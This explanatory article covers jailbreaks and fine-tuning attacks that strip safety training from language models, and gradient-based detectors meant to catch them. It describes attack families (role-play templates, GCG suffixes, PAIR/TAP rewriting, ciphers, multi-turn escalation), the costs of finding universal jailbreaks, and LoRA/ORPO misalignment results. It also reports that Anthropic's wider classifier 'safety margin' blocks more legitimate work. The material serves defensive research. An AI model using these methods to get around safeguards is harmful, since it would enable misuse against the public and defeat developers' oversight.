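# How cheaply safety-tuned language models can be broken, and what detectors that read gradients can do about it

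## Safety tuning, attacks on it, and what a gradient is

Safety tuning is the stage of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It works well when people ask plainly, but splitting a request into parts may get around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to hot-wire a car. The user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car, and in another which of its wires have to touch. A model that would refuse the original request may answer both questions. Someone who can train the model can get around the refusal without changing the request, by briefly training the model further on examples of compliance.

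A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-tuned model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A fine-tuning attack is further training that weakens or removes safety tuning, whether or not anyone intended it to. Some researchers have tried to detect both using gradients. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For a given prompt and reply, the gradient describes how a small change in each weight would make the reply more or less likely. If harmful requests all produce gradients that point in a similar direction, a detector could use this to catch an attempt before it succeeds, even when the wording looks innocent. But these gradients may mostly reflect how harmful requests tend to be worded, in which case rewording a request would get it past the detector too.

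### What safety tuning does to a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, after which it can continue a bread recipe or instructions for making a bomb. Safety tuning comes afterwards. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, mix these pairs into ordinary question-and-answer data and train the model to imitate all the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the data is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

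Large developers do more than this. *RISA* (2026) traces the methods from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human demonstrations and reinforcement learning on people's rankings of its answers, to those in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and then trains on the revisions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also train on worked examples of reasoning from a written safety policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits this approach to a method called deliberative alignment. In adversarial training, developers construct jailbreaks themselves and train the model to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse because a developer needs an example of a failure before training against it.

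Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models learn harmless phrases from the harmful training requests as cues for refusal, and then refuse innocent requests that contain them. The models therefore haven't quite learned a concept of harm, and a gradient detector built on the same model could also confuse wording with content. How a model produces refusals internally also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the methods spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and allowing small edits to correct refusals.

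Safety tuning mostly leaves a model's harmful abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, summarises earlier work that describes safety tuning as a "wrapper" over these abilities. The best evidence is how quickly the abilities come back. If safety tuning deleted what a model knew, an attacker would have to teach it the material from scratch, which is slow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such texts, whereas safeguards added after the main training had typically lasted no more than a few dozen steps. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise reports that further training can rapidly undo "unlearning", a family of methods meant to remove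 knowledge from a finished model.

The model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may survive too. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model can still represent a request as harmful internally while answering it. This is probably the main reason to expect a usable signal inside a model whose refusals have failed.

### What an attacker can reach

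Most attackers can only send text to a model, through a chatbot or a programming interface (an API), and read its replies, so they can only attempt jailbreaks. Known tricks include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language rare in the training data, and filling the prompt with invented examples of the model complying. Bengio and colleagues note that many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but that people keep finding new ones.

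A fine-tuning API also lets a customer have the model trained on their own examples. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired replies, OpenAI updates the model's weights on them, and the customer gets the name of a private model to send prompts to. The weights never leave the company. An attacker can put harmful examples in the file, or examples that look harmless but still weaken the model's refusals. A related attacker has no account and slips bad examples into somebody else's training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most common assumption in the research literature.

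OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new users on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing users after 6 January 2027. Google Cloud still tunes its Gemini models on customers' data, using examples to imitate, preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. An attacker can train it on any data, unmonitored, and remove any filter that came with it. The developer can't recall copies once they have been downloaded.

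Computing a model's gradients requires its weights. A provider that keeps the weights private can run a gradient check on its users' prompts or its customers' files, and an attacker can't compute the same gradients on that model. Someone who has downloaded the model can compute them as well as the developer can, and has no reason to leave the check on.

### Loss, gradient and one training step

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. For a prompt x and a target reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (words or pieces of words), the usual loss adds up how improbable the model finds each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

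L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A reply the model would have given anyway has a loss near zero, and an improbable one has a high loss.

Suppose a toy model takes two numbers from a prompt. The first, x₁, measures how much the prompt resembles a how-to question. The second, x₂, measures how close the subject is to something forbidden, and is negative for plainly harmless subjects. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then starts its reply with "Sure" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and with "Sorry" otherwise. Its two weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1, so forbidden subjects make "Sure" less likely.

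Prompt A is a harmful how-to question with inputs (1, 2). These give z = −1.5 and p = 0.18, so the model mostly refuses. If the target reply is "Sure", the loss is −ln p, or about 1.70.

The gradient lists how fast that loss would change with each weight. Backpropagation finds it by starting at the loss and working backwards. The loss changes with z at a rate of p − 1 = −0.82, and z changes with w₁ at a rate of x₁ = 1 and with w₂ at a rate of x₂ = 2. Multiplying the rates along each path gives the gradient (−0.82, −1.64), so raising either weight would lower the loss, and raising w₂ would lower it twice as fast. In a real network, the same multiplication runs back through dozens of layers, and one backward pass yields an entry for every parameter.

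A training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 the weights become 0.58 and −0.84, the loss on prompt A falls from 1.70 to 1.38, and the chance of "Sure" rises from 18% to 25%. This is a fine-tuning attack in miniature, and it affects more than prompt A:

| Prompt | Inputs | Cosine similarity with A's gradient | Chance of "Sure" before the step | Chance after the step |
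|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful how-to question | (1, 2) | 1 | 18% | 25% |
| B, another harmful how-to question | (2, 3) | 0.99 | 12% | 21% |
| C, harmless how-to question | (2, −1) | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Nobody trained the model on B, yet its refusal of B weakened as well, while its behaviour on C stayed exactly where it was. The column of cosine similarities would have predicted this. For two gradients g and h,

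cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g · h, the dot product, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The measure runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). Dividing by the lengths leaves only the gradient direction, meaning the relative sizes and signs of the entries. C's gradient is about a seventh as long as A's, because "Sure" was already the likely reply to C, and the cosine ignores that. The price is that a cosine carries no information about how large a change would be.

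### What a gradient adds to the text

The toy result follows from a general rule, which Barez and colleagues derive in a few lines. After one small training step on example m, the loss on some other example changes by approximately

−η × (gradient on the other example · gradient on m)

The rule predicts a drop of 0.58 for B, and the actual drop is 0.55. The prediction is slightly off because the rule treats the loss as a straight line over the length of the step, and such errors add up over a long training run.

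So a gradient describes how training on an example would change a particular model, whereas a text filter uses only the words. The simplest filters look for phrases such as "how to make a bomb" and miss the same request in Morse code. A filter that is itself a language model can recognise a paraphrase, but its verdict still depends only on the text, not on which model will be trained on it.

Gradient attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour by comparing their gradients with that behaviour's gradient. It can find examples that involve the same task as the prompt even when their subject is different. Barez and colleagues asked a model to translate an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, then used a gradient-based method to look for the training text behind the result. The method found English sentences about a singer's career with their Chinese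 translations. These mention neither a frisbee nor a dog, so a search for matching strings would have missed them.

That is encouraging for detecting harmful intent under innocent wording, though it's one example. The toy model also shows how the idea could fail. Its gradient is always a multiple of its input (x₁, x₂), so if x₁ and x₂ had measured politeness and length, the same arithmetic would have sorted prompts by those instead. Gradients in real networks depend on their inputs in a similar way, though it's harder to see. Each layer's gradient combines the incoming activations (the internal numbers the model computes while reading) with an error signal from the layers above. Activations reflect vocabulary and style as well as meaning, and no theorem guarantees that meaning dominates.

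### Judging prompts and judging training data

Gradient detectors have two uses, and the argument for them is much tighter in one than in the other.

When a customer uploads training data, each example already contains a prompt and a reply, and the provider is about to use its gradient to update the model, so the rule above applies directly. Training on an example whose gradient resembles those of known harmful examples will, to a first approximation, make the model more compliant with harmful requests, and the provider can drop the example before training.

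A prompt to a chatbot comes without a reply, so the detector has to supply one, usually the single word "Sure". It computes the gradient that training on this pair would produce, although the model won't train on it, and compares the result with a reference gradient, a stored average over known harmful prompts. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector of this kind and suggested using it to screen fine-tuning data as well. In its experiments, harmful prompts paired with "Sure" had similar gradients. The rule about training steps doesn't imply this similarity, so using gradients to detect harmful prompts depends more heavily on testing.

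### Scoring a detector

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of jailbreak detectors, defines the pass rate as the share of jailbreaks that the detector fails to flag, and the attack success rate as the share that get past both the detector and the model's own refusals. Suppose testers send 200 jailbreaks to a chatbot with a detector in front of it. If the detector misses 30, the pass rate is 15%. If the model then refuses 18 of those 30, it gives 12 harmful answers, and the attack success rate is 6%. The pass rate is the better guide to the detector itself, because the model's refusals can keep the attack success rate low even when the detector is mediocre. The false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, measures how often it gets in the way of ordinary users.

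All three depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Two other scores, AUC and AUPRC, cover every threshold, and the best value for both is 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful items that the detector flags). A detector that guesses flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, so its precision at any threshold, and therefore its AUPRC, equals the share of harmful items in the test set. On XSTest, one of the two test sets that Xie and colleagues used, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.44. An AUPRC of 0.6 would therefore be poor on XSTest, though it would be impressive on a test set where 5% of the prompts are harmful.

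Harmful prompts are usually much rarer in real traffic than in a test set. If a thousand of a million prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1% raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. Test scores also describe only the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it, will normally do better than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

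## Jailbreaking by prompt and what it costs in 2026

A jailbreak needs wording that changes the model's answer without changing what the attacker is asking for. Attackers rarely have to invent this wording, because papers, forums and code repositories contain many examples. The examples look very different but exploit only a few weaknesses.

### The main families

The simplest jailbreaks are handwritten templates. Many use role-play, giving the model a character to play or a document to complete so that a harmful answer is the natural continuation. Others use persuasion, such as a claim of authority or a professional reason for asking. Both exploit the model's training to follow instructions and fit its answer to the context. Anyone can put a new request into an old template, but a developer who has seen the template can train against it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues,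 2026) adapted published ideas instead of copying the prompts, because providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely.

An attacker can use a program to search for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. The string often looks like gibberish. The best-known method, GCG, uses gradients to estimate how changing each token of the prompt would affect the loss on a compliant reply, then swaps tokens without changing the model's weights. The attacker needs access to a model's weights to do this, but a string that works on one model may also work on others. Some newer methods use only the target model's replies.

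An attacker can also use a second language model to revise the prompt in response to each refusal. The PAIR method revises a single prompt repeatedly, while TAP builds a tree of alternatives and drops the unpromising branches. The resulting prompts are fluent and specific to one request, so a filter can't catch them by looking for a fixed phrase.

Disguise changes the form of a request but not its meaning. The attacker translates the request, encodes it with a cipher, replaces the words that reveal its purpose or turns the text into an image. This works if the model can still interpret the request but its safety training, or a filter in front of it, doesn't cover that form.

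In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation, asking in each message for only a little more than the model has already given. The security vendor Cisco compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. It fell for three Amazon models, so extra turns don't always help the attacker.

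### Why refusals give way

One common explanation for why jailbreaks work is that helpfulness and safety can conflict. Training rewards a model for doing what users ask and also for refusing some requests. Most prompts don't bring these aims into conflict, but jailbreaks are designed to, by giving the model strong reasons to comply.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found replies that look like a compromise between refusing and complying. One began by declining to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics anyway as things "to recognise". This is roughly what one would expect from a model with competing aims, but a model that had learned refusal as a stock opening phrase might also reply this way.

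The other explanation is that a model can understand requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse them. General training includes many languages, formats and codes, whereas safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly plain requests. Timm and colleagues suggest this gap as one reason disguises work.

A developer can close a gap in coverage by training on the missing forms, and Franco's results for fixed disguises, below, suggest that Anthropic has mostly done so. Competing aims are harder to deal with because novelists and security testers sometimes do have the reasons that jailbreak prompts falsely give, and a model that rejected all such reasons would refuse their legitimate requests.

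Neither explanation requires the model to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. When Timm and colleagues asked their target models whether the bare chemistry and explosives requests in their test were harmful, every model classified almost all of them as harmful. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all of them.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models at the time: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

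The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, and the harmful aim of the other half was obvious. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500.

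The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Automated judges counted an answer as a success if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. On 600 answers that the researchers also labelled by hand, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals are probably too low.

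| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

In the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, $58 is the average cost of a Grok 4.5 jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains. The report's cost table shows no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The announcement also gives $24 as the figure for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone.

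These averages divide what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker takes the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. Only a combination that succeeds on at least four of them is tested on the other 95 requests in the full set of 103. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the first stage, and one in fifty passes both. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and goes through about 50 combinations, for a total of roughly $44. The last factor raises this estimate when the successful jailbreaks are mostly variations on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate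 weaknesses to find. If each successful jailbreak had one exact duplicate and nothing in common with the rest, the estimate would double to $88.

By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again leaving out biology. Grok's $206 figure is for cyber, even though the simple average there is $24. An attacker who skips the eight-request trial pays far more, up to $6,200 for Gemini in cyber. The dollar figures depend heavily on such choices, but the models ranked the same under every setting the researchers tried.

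The $14,000 is a minimum price that FAR.AI calculated from failed attempts. When a thousand random candidates all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a thousand would succeed, and FAR.AI converts a limit of this kind into a price. The result reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the defence. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same minimum in biology, $14,200.

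A skilled red-teamer's combinations worked far more often than random ones. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer mostly did better against models that random search could already break, and still found no universal jailbreaks for the Claude and GPT models.

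All of these attacks were static, meaning they didn't change in response to the target's answers. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The prices are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own toolkit.

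A zero in the table doesn't mean that nobody can break the system. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. At the other extreme, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. One public jailbreak for the previous version still worked on it unchanged.

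### Attacks that adapt

Franco's study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence includes the adaptive attacks that the leaderboard leaves out. It covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from copyright and bad medical advice to malware and child exploitation. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks without human help. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

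| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), on part of the requests | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates and disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed templates and disguises barely worked, which fits the leaderboard's zeros for Anthropic. Rewriting worked much better, and it worked quickly, with more successes at the first step of the tree search than at any later one. The 393 successful tree searches against Fable 5 are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak, because a tree search tailors its prompt to one request, while FAR.AI needed a single combination to work on 54 out of 72. The subjects differ too, and only 0.6% of tree searches on cybersecurity requests succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 10.2% on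 child safety requests.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search is smaller than it looks. Across tree searches and persuasive messages together, Fable 5 gave empty replies to 44% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among tree searches that drew an answer, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Excluding empty replies barely changes the results for persuasion, where Fable 5.1 remains by far the weakest of the three, with an attack success rate of 9.5%.

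That is an odd result for the newest model. It may partly reflect a change in the test, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, but that change seems unlikely to explain everything. A stronger attacker should have done better on every test, yet the success rate of tree searches on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Automated judges produced all of these figures, and nobody has checked them by hand on a large scale.

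The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt, either one message or a multi-turn conversation, breaks a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%.

These rates are low for one try, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 24 tries at 2.9%, or 11 tries at 6.2%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent: some requests are much harder than others, and a provider may suspend the account. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in late November, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super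 VL.

Grok also has a newer version, Grok 4.7, which the security vendor F5 ranks third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 may therefore be of little use to buyers assessing the current product.

### Robust models and robust systems

FAR.AI sent its prompts through the companies' own interfaces, so it tested the whole deployed system, of which the model is only one part. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) distinguishes safeguards built into the model (filtering its training data or training it to refuse) from those applied at deployment (monitoring its use and controlling who gets access).

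An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer and can block that too. The attacker has to get the request past the input classifier, get the main model to comply, and then get the harmful text past the output classifier. If each stage independently stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand would succeed. But a disguise that works against one stage may also work against another, so the layers help less than this calculation suggests.

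It therefore makes sense to combine layers that use different signals. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's intermediate reasoning, which may be in plain language even when the attacker has asked for an answer in code. They also recommend classifiers that read activations, which depend on how the model processes a request as well as on its wording. A gradient detector such as GradSafe would be another such layer, so its value depends partly on whether it catches attacks that the text classifiers miss.

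Anthropic's deployment of Fable 5 shows how much safety can depend on the layers around a model. The company also gives trusted organisations Claude Mythos, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes as the same model without the safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains classifiers to sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably fine, within what the company calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The other layers are access controls, safety training and later review of usage.

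Anthropic put classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues attribute both companies' strong results to more than a year of work on these defences. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team that tests models with the leading companies had broken every model it tried, but that this took much more effort than before.

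Test results can therefore describe quite different things. Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and warns that the study doesn't account for the filters and monitoring of a finished product. Franco treats Fable 5's empty replies as the model declining to answer, but a filter could produce them too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This comparison is realistic because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it doesn't show which developer's safety training is better.

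### How much harm a jailbreak does

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its release, because of what AI Frontiers describes as an alleged, narrow cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, after dealing with the problem. At the time, governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easily someone could use it. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws.

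Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that shows how such a rating can work. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique.

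The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. But if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would rate 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

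A jailbreak may also yield little because the answer is poor. Some replies start out compliant but give no usable detail, so a quick automatic check can exaggerate an attack's success. In Franco's study, the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes of repeated rewriting against Opus 4.8. A detailed answer may also be wrong. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were accurate, so its prices are for getting an answer, not necessarily a working method.

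Relying on jailbroken models to give wrong answers would be unwise. Earlier research found that jailbreaking made models' answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO got a plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from each platform in under 12 hours, and that GAO describes the attacks as verified and feasible.

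## Removing safety training by changing the weights

An attacker who can train the model has to remove its refusals only once, while one who relies on jailbreaks has to get past them again with every new request. Removing refusals this way also takes far less training than creating them did.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then asked it 330 other questions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After training on ten examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. Llama-2's share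 rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples, which took five training steps, and to 80% with fifty.

The test questions didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned something more general than ten answers. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concludes that the training removed the guardrails from bad behaviour that was already there, rather than adding new bad behaviour. That fits the description of safety tuning as a wrapper over intact abilities.

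OpenAI screened customers' training data in 2023, but the screening let all 100 harmful examples through. Its public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4 classified every example as harmful, so a better filter could have stopped this attack. To get around better filters, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the model to act as an assistant that always obeys. None of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of them. After this training, 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and up to 72.1% of Llama-2's got the worst grade.

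Ordinary customers can do milder damage by accident. Qi and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of worst-grade answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly did slightly less harm. Mixing refusals into the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 91.8% to 23%.

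### Misaligning newer models, and repairing them

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for its fine-tuned versions. Among newer models, at least the small open-weight ones that researchers can freely test are still vulnerable. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

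The best known of these methods, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it (apart from a fixed scaling factor) with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training under 1% of the parameters needs much less memory, so one person with a single rented GPU can fine-tune a model of this size.

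Three other methods are variations on this idea. QLoRA compresses the frozen weights to save more memory, AdaLoRA gives the more important matrices a larger share of the adapter, and IA3 only trains factors that scale some activations up or down. All of these methods train the model to imitate example answers. The remaining two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. An attacker marks the harmful answer as preferred, where safety tuning would mark the refusal. DPO trains the model only on the comparison, while ORPO also trains it to imitate the preferred answer.

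Zhang and colleagues wrote 390 training examples in 13 categories of harm and tested the models on 1,900 other questions. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Its last column shows the results for imitation training that updates every weight.

| Model | Before | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO | All weights |
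|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 74 | 68 | 76 | 52 | 41 | 76 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 78 | 76 | 73 | 56 | 60 | 77 | 79 |
| GLM-4 9B | 25 | 75 | 64 | 49 | 34 | 43 | 69 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 80 | 51 |
| Average | 29 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 75 | 71 |

ORPO has the highest average, but only because of Gemma 2. On the other three models, LoRA does about as well. Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain why Gemma 2 resists most methods, because developers don't publish their safety data. This resistance isn't much of a defence, since an attacker can try another method.

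The starting figures look high for safety-tuned models, partly because the test counts some legal, financial and medical advice as unsafe, so the increases are more informative than the totals.

The attacks needed little data. Training with LoRA on just 13 examples, one per category, sharply increased unsafe answers from every model except Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at about five examples per category. The models also kept most of their general ability. Average scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense fell from 74.7 to 73.6 with ORPO and to 68.5 with LoRA.

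Restoring safety was harder. Zhang and colleagues trained misaligned copies of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on up to 950 examples from public safety datasets. DPO generally worked best on Llama 3.1, though it somewhat reduced the model's general ability and was less effective on copies misaligned with LoRA or QLoRA. The results depended heavily on the dataset. With one of the two datasets, the first round of repair with ORPO reduced Llama 3.1's unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. When the original attack had failed to misalign Gemma 2, some repairs made it less safe.

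ORPO succeeds as an attack and DPO as a repair, probably because ORPO imitates example answers while DPO learns from comparisons between answers. An attacker wants to replace one fairly standard kind of reply, the refusal, and imitation teaches the model what to say instead. In Gemma 2, DPO made refusal less likely but left the replies hesitant, whereas ORPO taught the model to answer. A repair needs to produce good behaviour on a wide range of questions, and a model that imitates a few hundred safe answers may learn their wording more than the preference behind them.

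### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Harmful examples damage safety training by teaching the model to do what it should refuse. The damage from harmless examples is harder to explain, because they contain no harmful requests.

The toy model from earlier shows one way that training on harmless questions can weaken refusals. Its weight w₁ makes it more likely to answer how-to questions, and its weight w₂ makes it less likely to answer when the subject is forbidden. Suppose someone trains it to reply "Sure" to a how-to question on a neutral subject, with inputs (2, 0). Because the second input is zero, w₂ never changes, but w₁ rises with every step. After 100 steps at the same learning rate as before, the chance of "Sure" on harmful prompt A has risen from 18% to 46%, because the model's general tendency to answer how-to questions now nearly cancels out its unchanged response to the forbidden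 subject.

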